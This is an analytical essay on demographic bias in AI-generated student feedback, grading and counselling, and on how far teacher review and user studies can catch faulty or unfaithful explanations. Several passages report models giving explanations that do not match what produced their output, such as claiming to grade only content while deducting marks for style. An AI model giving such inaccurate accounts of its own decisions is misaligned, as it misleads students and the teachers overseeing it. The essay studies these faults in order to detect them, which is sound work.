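Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested gender cues inside an essay separately from statements about its author. They had six models write feedback on 600 student essays. In the first experiment, they used a list of 192 word pairs to replace male words with female ones in 300 essays, so that "he" became "she" and "cowboys" became "cowgirls", and to do the reverse in another 300. In the second experiment, they left all 600 essays unchanged and varied the prompt, which described the author as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school, or Alex from a mixed school.

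Software converted each piece of feedback into a list of 3,072 numbers, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers measured the average distance between the two groups' feedback, then shuffled the group labels 5,000 times to see what distance would arise by chance. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, which measures differences in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

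| Model | Male words made female | Female words made male | Author a boy or a girl |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the first column. When the researchers sent 300 unaltered essays twice, the distance differed from the shuffled average by at most 0.0003, compared with 0.0075 to 0.0107 when they changed male words to female ones.

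But a distance does not show that anyone got worse feedback, and part of it may have a cause other than bias. The first experiment changed the essays, and feedback often repeats an essay's words. In one published sample, the feedback praises a student's passion for the "Seagoing Cowgirls", a phrase the researchers created by altering an essay about the Seagoing Cowboys. If many of the essays with male words were on that subject, this repetition could explain why only one direction of swapping had an effect. In the second experiment, any feedback that addressed the student as Emily or John would differ for that reason alone. The prompt changed the type of school as well as the author's gender.

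Du and colleagues also compared the wording of the feedback. When they replaced male words with female ones, Llama 3 8B's feedback became more personal, with "you" and similar pronouns rising from 8.5 to 15.8 per 100 words. Their more serious claim is that models gave boys more freedom to decide how to revise, with phrases like "you could", and gave girls more orders. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-4o mini's score for such supportive language was 28.0 for boys, 27.1 for girls and 25.5 for students of unspecified gender, so girls received more of it than the neutral group.

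### Do the scores change too?

Students can't ignore a lower mark the way they can ignore a patronising comment. Hardy had ChatGPT score the same third-grade essay twice, changing only the word "White" to "Black" in the description of the student, and the "White" student got the higher score. This single example shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often.

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues collected far more data, from newer models, for *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026). They asked six models, including GPT-5.2, to act as a school counsellor and choose one of four answers to questions about a student, such as whether the student belonged in remedial or advanced classes. They collected 243,000 answers about student descriptions that differed only in race and gender, family income or immigrant background.

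When the prompt contained little more than the label, the models rated low-income students 0.59 points lower than "a student" in questions about plans after graduation, on a scale from 1 to 4, and affluent students 0.39 points higher. Details reduced these differences. Across all groups, they averaged 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance. GPT-5.2 was the least biased model, with a significant overall difference for only one of 14 groups. One of the DeepSeek models still favoured labelled students by 0.29 points when the prompt included average grades and attendance figures. A school that asks a model about Jonas's placement should therefore give it his actual record, but can't assume that this will be enough for every model.

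Students can also lose marks for how they write, even when the model is given no label describing them. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 answers in standard academic English. They then rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, keeping the content the same. They told two open models to grade only the content and not to penalise style. On essays, Llama 3.3 70B still deducted an average of 1.90 points out of 10 for informal language and 1.35 for non-native phrasing. Qwen 2.5 72B deducted 1.20 and 0.90. In mathematics and programming, the models deducted little or nothing. If a model that deducts marks for style explains that it graded only the content, as instructed, its explanation is wrong.

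Results from real exams are harder to interpret. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained for essay scoring to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test that many universities use for admissions. The writers had 11 first languages, and human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within the same band, the model scored speakers of four European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher, on a five-point scale, than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The model's rating matched the human rating for 86% of high-band essays by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

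Gayed gives two possible explanations for the gap. The model may penalise features of East Asian writers' English that the marking criteria don't cover, or the European writers' essays may be better within each broad band. The human ratings give the second explanation some support. Raters placed 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of Japanese speakers', and ranking the 11 languages by this share gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how generously the model scored them. A group with many high-band essays probably also has more medium-band essays that only just missed the high band. The raters' original half-point scores could show how much of the gap this explains, but the public data contain only the bands.

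An earlier study by the testing organisation ETS has a similar complication. According to The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o marked more than 13,000 school essays and, relative to human scores, penalised Asian American students more than other groups. FutureEd's *From the Field* points out that humans had given 732 perfect scores and GPT-4o only three. Asian American students had the highest scores, so a model that almost never gave full marks would lower their scores the most, even if it did not respond to their identity.

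The closest evidence on disability comes from hiring. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) found that language models consistently favoured job candidates who said they had no disability over equally qualified candidates who disclosed one or declined to answer.

### When a learning disability should change the feedback

Nora, an invented fourteen-year-old, has dyslexia, which makes reading and spelling difficult. Her essay argues that every student should do community service. It has nine spelling mistakes and ignores the obvious objection that some students have jobs after school.

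A good teacher who knew about Nora's dyslexia might write short comments in plain words, correct only two or three of the misspellings, and ask her to answer the objection. A worse teacher might write "Great start!", suggest shorter sentences, and not mention the objection. Comparing feedback on identical essays, with and without the description of the student, would show a difference in both cases, although the first teacher makes the feedback easier to use and the second expects less of Nora's argument.

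The examples in Tan and colleagues' study look more like the second. For a student described as learning-disabled, GPT-4o suggested splitting a sentence to help readers who struggle with long ones, which simplifies the essay rather than the comment. For a student with no description, GPT-3.5 Turbo asked for a more precise word and a fuller explanation of how community service makes a community safer. The label did not justify this difference, because "learning disability" also covers difficulties with arithmetic and so does not, on its own, show that a student's sentences should be shorter.

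Deleting every description of the student from the prompt would prevent some stereotyping, but it would also prevent the model from adapting its feedback to the student's needs. A model that isn't told about Nora's dyslexia, for example, might give her nine spelling corrections that distract from her argument. Tan and colleagues write that adapting feedback to students is "not inherently undesirable" and may be better than ignoring their differences, as long as the approach is explicit and someone is accountable for it.

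To tell the two apart, a school first needs to know whether the model adapted its feedback to a need recorded in Nora's support plan or visible in her essay, or only to the name of a category. In the experiments, the descriptions of students were unrelated to the essays, so nothing in the writing justified the shift from reasoning to verb tenses in the comments for supposed English learners. A student's race or sex implies no learning need, so differences based on those labels are much harder to defend.

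The school also needs to know whether the feedback is still as demanding. Counting words is a poor way to find out, because good support for Nora would also contain more simple words. Zhao and colleagues' measures of tutoring are more useful. They record whether the tutor identifies the mistake, breaks the problem into steps, gives a next step the student can act on, avoids revealing the answer, and keeps a tone that is neither discouraging nor falsely approving. More small steps towards solving the same problem would suggest support, while revealing the answer sooner or praising a wrong one would suggest lower expectations.

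Neither check shows whether Nora learns more. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign students with dyslexia to receive adapted or ordinary feedback, then compare the essays they later write without help. No students used the feedback in the experiments by Tan, Du, Zhao and their colleagues, so those experiments can't show which adaptations work.

Grades leave less room for adaptation than comments do. A school may decide not to deduct marks for Nora's spelling, but it should do so openly and say so in the reasons for her grade. Otherwise, the criteria and the explanation of which ones she failed to meet should be the same for her as for everyone else.

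### Do teachers do the same?

Teachers' feedback shows many of the same patterns. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially White teachers, overpraised minority students and held back criticism for fear of appearing racist. Other studies found that teachers expected less of English learners and students with learning disabilities. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit", since they learn from large amounts of human writing.

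More recent evidence suggests that good intentions don't remove the problem. *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations leads to...* (Evaristo, 2026) describes an American study of nearly 1,000 elementary and middle school teachers. A prompt to set high expectations made their comments more specific, but also brought out small differences by race and gender in what they wrote about students' ability and effort in mathematics.

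The models' biases only partly matched teachers' in Adamczyk and colleagues' study. Like teachers' expectations, the models' were lower for poorer students and higher for Asian students. But the models rated African American girls' college prospects above those of an unlabelled student, whereas teachers tend to underestimate Black students. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that the models' training may have overcorrected for bias. A school therefore can't predict a model's biases from those of its teachers.

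The comparison with teachers is a good reason not to assume that the work would be fair if teachers did it instead. It doesn't show that models are no worse than teachers, because none of these studies gave both the same essays with the same descriptions. Nora is entitled to equal treatment from a model even if her teacher wouldn't have provided it. A model's bias, unlike one teacher's, could also affect her in every class.

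In many schools, a teacher will approve or edit what a model drafts. The teacher might correct the model's bias, or share it and let it through. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a registered trial designed to study how AI tools interact with teachers' judgement. Teachers grade identical work under randomly assigned student names, and the researchers measure how much the grades differ by name.

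## What can teachers find by reviewing the explanations?

A school that knows its software can give wrong or unequal explanations will probably ask teachers to read them before students do. In this expert pedagogical review, teachers or other education specialists check whether the explanations are correct, fair and useful to the learner. They can find many faults by reading, but they can't tell from the text alone whether an explanation gives the real reason for a decision.

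### What a teacher can see

Suppose Jonas's mathematics teacher receives this draft: "Jonas is in the remedial class because his midterm mark of 48 shows gaps in algebra, such as solving quadratic equations by differentiation. He is not capable of advanced work. He should visit the help desk on Thursdays." She knows that differentiation doesn't solve quadratic equations, that nobody should write the second sentence to a sixteen-year-old, and that the help desk is closed on Thursdays. After she corrects all three, the letter is polite and sensible, but it still wrongly gives algebra as the reason for his placement and leaves out the help-desk visits.

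| Question about the letter | What the teacher needs to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the mathematics right? | Knowledge of the subject |
| Do the tone and level suit Jonas? | The letter and some experience of teaching |
| Can he follow the advice? | Knowledge of the school |
| Is 48 his real mark? | His record |
| Did algebra affect the prediction? | The model's inputs and the SHAP table |
| Do similar students get similar letters? | Many letters and records |

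A reviewer who knows the subject could add a diagnosis that the model left out. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compares university instructors' feedback with that of language models. Instructors pointed out a misconception in 15.0% of their feedback, and the models in 4.8% to 7.4%. For the weakest answers, graded 0 to 2, the figures were 31.5% for instructors and 5% to 7% for models, and the models praised about half of these answers. But the instructors were writing their own feedback, not reviewing a model's, so the study doesn't show how often a teacher who reads a model's pleasant comment would notice that something is missing.

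Teachers can also see when a comment doesn't fit the grade beside it. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), schoolteachers who tried an AI grading platform had to resolve such mismatches. But a comment that fits the grade raises no suspicion, even if it has nothing to do with how the software produced the grade.

Teachers agree less about what makes an explanation helpful than about whether it is correct. Teachers in *Partnering with AI* (2025) rated a language model's feedback on programming exercises as correct in 55 of 60 cases and partially correct in the other five, but they disagreed about whether pointing out a missing calculation was effective.

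### What four studies asked educators to judge

Deriyeva and Paassen (2025), in *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, showed 12 university educators a dashboard with a student's estimated skills. Each educator saw three versions, one without explanations or recommendations, one with both written by human teachers, and one with both written by the language model Qwen 32B. They then filled in questionnaires about trust and satisfaction. They rated the model's text much higher than the teachers', by 1.34 standard deviations for explanations and 0.95 for recommendations.

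The educators could have compared each explanation with the skill estimates on the dashboard, but the questionnaires measured their satisfaction, not whether the explanations matched the estimates. Deriyeva and Paassen describe the model's texts as more extensive and detailed than the teachers' texts, which they acknowledge had imperfections, so the educators may simply have preferred thoroughness. The study also used only two simulated students, too few to show how often the model makes mistakes.

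In *Improving Course Recommendation Systems with Explainable AI* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), three instructors at an engineering school rated 120 explanations for clarity, effectiveness, relevance and specificity on a scale from 1 to 6. A recommendation model had chosen five courses for each of six students, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had explained each choice four times, with a different prompt each time. Average ratings were between 2.8 and 4.2 for the simplest prompt and between 5.0 and 5.4 for the most detailed one.

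Gemini received the other model's course recommendations but not the reasons for them. It justified recommending an advanced communication course by citing the student's grade of 80 in the introductory one. The recommendation model also used the semester in which students take each course, so it may have suggested this one mainly because students usually take it at that point. The instructors could usefully judge whether the course suited the student, but they had no way to judge whether Gemini had given the real reason for the recommendation.

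The most experienced of the three, a course coordinator, gave lower ratings than the others. Li and colleagues conclude that the explanations are more helpful to people with less experience. But the coordinator may have seen faults that the other two missed.

In *LLMs as Educational Analysts* (Davalos, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), five teachers reviewed a report by GPT-4o on how American fifth-graders had read a passage about women's suffrage. They rated the helpfulness of its six sections from 1 to 5. They found the summary too dense and the recommendations too generic. The section with the highest average rating, 4.2, sorted the students into groups such as "Steady Comprehenders" and "Advanced Readers".

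The researchers had formed these groups from eye-tracking data and measured how distinct they were on a scale from −1 to 1. The groups scored only 0.16, so they overlapped heavily. The report left this out, and the teachers had no data that would have shown it. The teachers may have liked the section because it made the groups look more distinct than they were.

An older study came closest to testing whether educators can recognise a false explanation, though it used charts rather than prose. Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting the Explainers*, interviewed 26 university educators, five of them as a pilot, about models that predicted whether students would pass a course. The other 21 each saw three unlabelled charts for each of two courses: one from LIME, one from SHAP, and one that the researchers had falsified by turning signs of passing into signs of failing. The educators then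 chose the chart they agreed with most.

Based on the reported percentages, educators chose a falsified chart in 12 of 42 cases. Choosing at random would have given 14 on average. Only three educators chose the same method for both courses. Swamy and colleagues suggest that educators trusted whichever chart fitted their beliefs, but the factors the educators had named beforehand matched their chosen chart in only about 26% of cases. LIME and SHAP also disagreed with each other, and the educators had no access to the model, so they probably could not have done much better.

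None of the four studies had reviewers check whether an explanation was faithful, meaning that it matched what had produced the prediction. The reviewers' high ratings are therefore evidence only that educators found the explanations plausible.

### Do teachers correct the AI when it is wrong?

Schools often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who checks the software's output and can override it. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou says that whether such oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

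*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five-part answer, a list showing which parts were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The answer had either four correct parts and deserved an 8, or one correct part and deserved a 2. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an AI had. Each teacher then graded the answer themselves.

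| Deserved grade | Suggested grade | Average error if a "colleague" suggested it | Average error if an "AI" suggested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 5 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%, when the suggested grade was too harsh. It made no significant difference when the grade was too generous.

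All four averages are worrying. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off, so teachers on average removed at most about half of the error, even though they could have found the right grade by counting the correct parts. Some may have given extra marks for effort or thought that some parts mattered more, but that can't explain the effect of the label, because the researchers assigned it at random.

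The teachers deferred to the AI even though, on average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students at all. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". The paper is unclear about why they deferred. It attributes most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more able than a colleague, but also reports that they rated the AI's ability lower.

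Overly harsh AI scores may affect some students more than others. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) examines 11 ways of using AI to score written explanations in physics. In all 11, students who wrote less well were more likely to get a lower score from the AI than from an expert, and in five the relationship was statistically significant. If teachers tend to let harsh AI grades stand, their review will help these students least.

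Goulas and colleagues gave teachers no reasons for the wrong grade. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that giving reasons made wrong verdicts harder to catch, even though a bad argument can reveal a bad verdict. The researchers asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 gave its own verdict on each case, and the researchers chose the cases so that 4 of every 20 verdicts were wrong. The table shows the results for the trained tutors.

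| What the tutors saw | Tutors' errors when GPT-4 was wrong | Tutors' errors when GPT-4 was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 25% | 70% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 21% | 70% |
| Verdict and highlighted passages | 65% | 20% | 71% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75% | 16% | 73% |
| Verdict, highlights and reasons | 72% | 16% | 73% |

Written reasons made tutors more likely to accept GPT-4's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Highlighting had no significant effect in either case. The tutors' overall accuracy hardly changed and stayed below the 80% they would have reached by always agreeing with GPT-4. But the first column matters most for a student whose grade is wrong, and written reasons made those results worse.

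The tutors spent only about ten seconds on each case with written reasons, so a teacher who reads a whole essay might be harder to persuade. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), a trial registered by the Greek study's team, should provide more direct evidence. It compares teachers who see no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with an explanation.

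In ordinary use, teachers leave most AI text as it is. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 AI drafts of feedback on short answers. The 117 teachers sent 78% of the drafts unchanged, and about half of the teachers never edited one. When they did edit, they mostly made the feedback shorter and simpler. The teachers had already marked each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect before the model wrote the feedback, and most of the drafts may have been fine. Without knowing how many contained errors, nobody can tell from the editing rate whether the teachers were checking properly.

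So human review is not a sufficient safeguard. Teachers correct some errors, but a school can't assume they will correct most of them, especially when the software gives persuasive reasons.

### Designing a review that finds errors

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a more promising arrangement, tested with 354 economics students and 11 teaching assistants at an American university. The software checked each essay against detailed criteria, such as whether it explains that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax. For each criterion, the software gave a yes or no, highlighted the relevant sentences and suggested a comment. A teaching assistant could reverse the yes or no with a checkbox, and students received only the comments that a teaching assistant added.

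The assistants overturned 11.3% of the verdicts. They said they judged each criterion themselves first and treated the software as a second opinion. Students revised their essays better with this feedback than with feedback assistants wrote without the software. However, the researchers scored the revisions with the same AI method that had produced the verdicts, which may have inflated the gain.

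Even here, it is unclear how many errors the assistants missed. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with about 85% of the software's verdicts, which suggests that the assistants should have overturned somewhat more than they did. On first drafts, the assistants changed 4.7 verdicts per essay in the first assignment and 0.7 in the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer criteria, but it could also have happened because the assistants had got used to agreeing with the software.

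A school can borrow several features of this design for Jonas's letter. His teacher should have the SHAP table, his record and the threshold beside the letter and look at them first, so that she knows which reasons to expect. She should then answer separate yes-or-no questions about the letter instead of rating its quality from 1 to 5. Is 48 the mark in his record? Does the letter say that his help-desk visits raised the estimate? Does it mention the 50% threshold? Does it give any reason that is not in the table?

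Some of these questions involve comparing numbers, which is dull work for a teacher and easier for software. Her time is better spent on the last question, because automated checks tend to miss plausible additions such as the gaps in algebra. To review the explanation of an essay grade, she would need the essay and the grades the model gave when parts of it were changed.

Rejecting a letter should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

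Two teachers should review some of the same letters independently, to show whether they understand the questions in the same way. The simple percentage of agreement can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose each teacher rejects 10 of 100 letters, and 4 of these are the same. They agree on 88 letters, the 4 that both rejected and the 84 that both approved. But two teachers who each rejected 10 letters at random would agree on about 82. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

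kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 88% agreement is much weaker than it sounds. Using a related measure, Li and colleagues found that agreement among their three instructors was 0.59 on whether an explanation was specific and only 0.22 on whether it was clear. Low agreement suggests that a question is vague or that reviewers need training. Teachers who agree can still be wrong, because they can overlook the same plausible error.

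To find out what reviewers overlook, the school can plant errors. It changes one thing in each of several carefully checked letters and mixes them with the ordinary ones, without telling the reviewers which are altered. The changes should resemble real mistakes. One letter might say that the help-desk visits lowered Jonas's risk, and another might cite gaps in algebra instead of the visits. The reviewers' catch rate is the share of planted errors they find, and the school should calculate it separately for each type of error. The school should remove the altered letters before sending anything to families.

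Reviewing explanations takes time, which is what most schools hope to save. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that a lecturer who marks 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words on each reads and writes a total of 85,000 words for one assignment. In Lu and colleagues' trial, the teaching assistants took about as long with the software as without it.

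### How many clean letters are enough?

If teachers review 100 randomly chosen letters and find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate for all letters is about 3%. An education authority that sends letters to 10,000 students could therefore still be sending about 300 faulty ones. If a share p of all letters is faulty, the chance that n random letters are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n.

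| Letters reviewed, all clean | Upper limit on the error rate | Possible faulty letters among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true number may be much lower, but the review can't rule these numbers out.

Small trials are even less reassuring because they can miss errors altogether. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examines 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a mock statistics exam and finds errors in 167, or 7%, although the model had received the correct answers. At that rate, a teacher who tries the software on ten random answers has a 48% chance of seeing no errors, and would have to check 42 to bring that chance below 5%. The errors were also unevenly spread. Of the 38 tasks, 13 had none, so a teacher who tested only a few tasks could easily have picked ones without errors.

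The same problem affects small groups of students. If only 10 of the 100 clean letters concern students with dyslexia, the error rate for that group could be as high as 26%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30% because it is less accurate for small samples.) A school that wants to know whether its letters treat these students fairly has to review more of their letters than a random sample would include.

These limits also hold only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice only some, the limit becomes roughly 3 ÷ (n × catch rate). Suppose the school plants 20 errors and the teachers find 14, a catch rate of 70%. If 100 letters then appear clean, the upper limit is 4.3%, or about 430 faulty letters among 10,000. Because 20 planted errors is a small sample, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 46%, which would raise the limit to 6.5%.

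A teacher who sees only the letter will almost never catch a false but plausible reason, such as gaps in algebra. Even if teachers approved 3,000 letters, the school would have no useful upper limit on how often this type of error occurs.

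## What do user studies with nothing at stake show about explanations?

Teachers who review Jonas's letter can find mathematical errors or an unkind sentence, but they can't tell how he would respond to it. He might misunderstand the threshold, believe a false reason or ignore the letter. Researchers study such responses by giving people explanations and recording what they think, answer or decide. The participants are often paid volunteers, or students whose grades don't depend on the result.

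### Why researchers use volunteers and invented records

Researchers can use volunteers and an invented student to study whether parents notice an error in a letter, such as the wrong number of help-desk visits. They can plant any error without changing anyone's placement or making a real student's marks public. They can also assign the letters at random, so that differences in the responses come from the letters. Sending wrong letters to half the families in a year group would be a more direct test, but no ethics committee should approve it, because some of those families would then fail to contest a placement they could have overturned.

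Past courses offer similar protection because their results are already settled. A researcher can run a predictive model on last year's records and compare its predictions with who failed. Practice exams let real students take part. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, for example, 70 students took a mock exam. Errors in the AI feedback could have confused them but could not have lowered their grades.

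### From no people to real students

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations into three levels by whether people take part and how realistic their task is.

| Level | Who does what | Example for Jonas's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | No people; a formula stands in for quality | Software counts how many contributions the letter reports in the right direction |
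| Human-grounded | People do a simplified task | Volunteers read the letter and predict what the model would have done if he had made four visits |
| Application-grounded | People do the real task | Families receive real letters, and the school records whether those with good grounds contest the placement |

Testing explanations with a formula instead of people costs little, and the accuracy scores for narratives are an example. But someone has to show that the formula measures something readers need. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such tests mainly for types of explanation that have already passed tests with people, for methods that are still immature, and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical.

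What a study with volunteers shows depends largely on the task. The easiest task is to choose the better of two explanations, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call a "basic face-validity test", meaning that it shows whether an explanation looks good. Harder tasks, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation or working out which change would have reversed it, can expose an unfaithful letter. Volunteers who read that gaps in algebra put Jonas in the remedial class would predict that fewer help-desk visits would have made no difference, and running the model with fewer visits would prove them wrong.

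Tests on the real task give the strongest evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the explanations with ones written by people. For a homework-hint system, for example, they suggest measuring whether students do better on a later test. They also want findings from each level of evaluation to guide the others, so that a simplified task keeps the most important parts of the real one.

### Feedback built from theories of explanation

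In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) ran tests at the first two levels. Their system explains predictions about students in three online courses, on digital signal processing, African cities and geomatics (the collection and mapping of geographic data). The researchers calculated 45 measures of behaviour, such as how regularly someone studied, from students' clicks on videos and quizzes in the first five weeks. A neural network used these measures to predict whether each student would pass. LIME and two counterfactual methods then explained each prediction.

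A language model turned the result into feedback in two steps. In the first, it received the prediction, the explanation method's output, the student's data and the syllabus, and wrote a report on the causes that mattered. The instructions for this step came from theories of how people explain things. According to one theory, people explain an event by what was unusual about it, so in one version of the prompt the model had to look for causes that were abnormal, recent and within the student's control. In another, it had to explain why the student was heading for one result rather than the other. The eight versions also included a plain instruction to reason step by step. In the second step, the model condensed the report into advice under the headings "Where am I going?", "How am I doing?" and "Where to next?", which came from educational research.

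These theories describe what people find satisfying in an explanation, which may differ from what influenced the model's output. If a prompt for Jonas's letter favoured causes he could still control, the letter would emphasise his homework and help-desk visits over his midterm mark, although the midterm contributed most to the output.

The researchers used the system with three language models to generate 21,915 explanations for 315 past students. To check so many, they wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text used the model's predicted outcome correctly. Three experts answered these questions for the same 42 reports, agreeing with a kappa of 0.71, and then divided up more reports to reach a total of 315. GPT-4o also annotated the 42 reports and gave the same answers as the experts 94.7% of the time, so the researchers had it annotate all the explanations.

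Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because about 92% of the answers in the published results are "yes". Chance alone would produce about 85% agreement. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.65, which is still close to the experts' agreement with one another, so GPT-4o was a reasonable substitute for them on the first step. For the final feedback, which a student would read, the researchers used different questions and relied on GPT-4o alone.

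The questions mostly tested whether the language model had followed its instructions. None of the general questions asked whether each factor had the right direction or size. The closest one asked whether the text was based on the explanation method's results, and its wording seems to have affected the answers. For one prompt, the published question asks whether the text is based "only" on those results, and 45% to 65% of the texts passed, depending on the explanation method. For at least four others, it asks whether the text is based "largely" on them, and more than 95% passed. If the stricter wording explains the gap, many of the texts from the other prompts probably also contain material that didn't come from the method's results.

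### What does a preference of 89.52% mean?

For the user study, Swamy and colleagues recruited 114 adult students through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The participants had to imagine taking the three courses. The geomatics course appeared in the instructions as "Elements of Geometry". Participants saw predictions about real past students as if the predictions were about them. For each course, they twice chose their favourite explanation from a set of four.

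Swamy and colleagues report that students preferred the new explanations to traditional ones 89.52% of the time. Each set contained three new explanations and one traditional one, so a student choosing at random would have picked a new one 75% of the time. The preference is still clear, because students chose the traditional explanation in about 10.5% of cases, less than half the 25% expected by chance.

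It is harder to say how often participants would choose one new explanation over one traditional one. If they judged each explanation on its own merits, and the three new ones split the 89.5% evenly, each new one would get 29.8%, against 10.5% for the traditional one. A new one would then win about 74% of direct contests (29.8 ÷ 40.3). If the new ones instead seemed nearly interchangeable, participants who liked their style would choose it whether they were offered one new explanation or three, and the figure would stay near 90%. The true figure is probably somewhere between.

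The paper gives no formula for its figure of 89.52%. If all 114 participants made six choices, there were 684 choices, but 612 of these would be 89.47% and 613 would be 89.62%. Some choices may be missing, or the researchers may have averaged several percentages. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

A bigger problem is that the new explanations differed from the traditional ones in many ways at once. The traditional ones referred to "this student" and used labels such as "StdTimeBetweenSessions", while the new ones addressed the reader as "you", named course topics and set out a plan for the coming weeks. The new explanations scored higher. For example, one contrastive version averaged 4.18 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.59 for the traditional explanations. But participants may simply have liked the plain wording or the plan. No theory scored significantly higher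 than another, so the ratings provide no evidence that the choice of theory mattered.

The participants also had no way to judge faithfulness. They had not taken the courses and could not run the model, and the researchers withheld the students' real results to avoid influencing the participants. The instructions described the model as "over 90% accurate". Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to students who passed and students who failed, was 90.8% in one course but 80.3% and 76.8% in the other two. Only 9.9% of students passed the course with the 80.3% figure, which was on African cities, so a model that predicted failure for everyone would have had an ordinary accuracy of about 90%.

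### Improvement inside a simulation

Swamy and colleagues also report that the explanations can improve students' performance by 13.5% to 20.7% on average, depending on the explanation method. They calculated these gains from a model's predictions and did not measure any student's actual performance. Participants read their preferred explanation and chose one of ten actions for the following week, such as attempting more problems. The researchers then took the records of six past students, raised the measures that matched the chosen action, and used the model to estimate the students' results again.

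The participants chose actions that the model associates with success, but those actions may not cause it. The simulation also assumes that people do what they say they will. Participants could have chosen well without reading an explanation, because almost all of the ten actions were sensible study advice. The most popular, for example, was to study more regularly.

The same test would even count a promise from Jonas to stop going to the help desk as an improvement. Swamy and colleagues call for a larger study before anyone generalises from the simulation, but even a very large simulation would have this fault.

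### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, measured learning as well as opinions. They taught 400 American adults, all of whom had failed a similar problem, to write equations for fences, such as one around a yard with a ten-foot gate. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also received a standard explanation, and a third received the standard explanation plus an AI's account of their error. In the fourth group, an AI tutor guided participants to the answer by asking questions.

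The three groups that received explanations or tutoring rated their feedback 0.45 standard deviations more helpful than the first group rated theirs. Their scores on a test right afterwards were not reliably higher, although the study could have missed a small benefit. Explaining people's own errors to them worked no better than the standard explanation.

Tutoring did raise scores on the skills participants had practised, by 9 percentage points over explanations alone, a difference that was just statistically significant. Participants with the tutor spent nearly twice as long on the practice, yet found it less frustrating and rated the feedback more highly. So people sometimes do like feedback that teaches them. But judging by the ratings alone, explanations also seemed worth adding to the correct answer, and the test gave little support for that. Jonas's parents might likewise appreciate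 a letter that explains his algebra mistakes, even if it doesn't improve his algebra.

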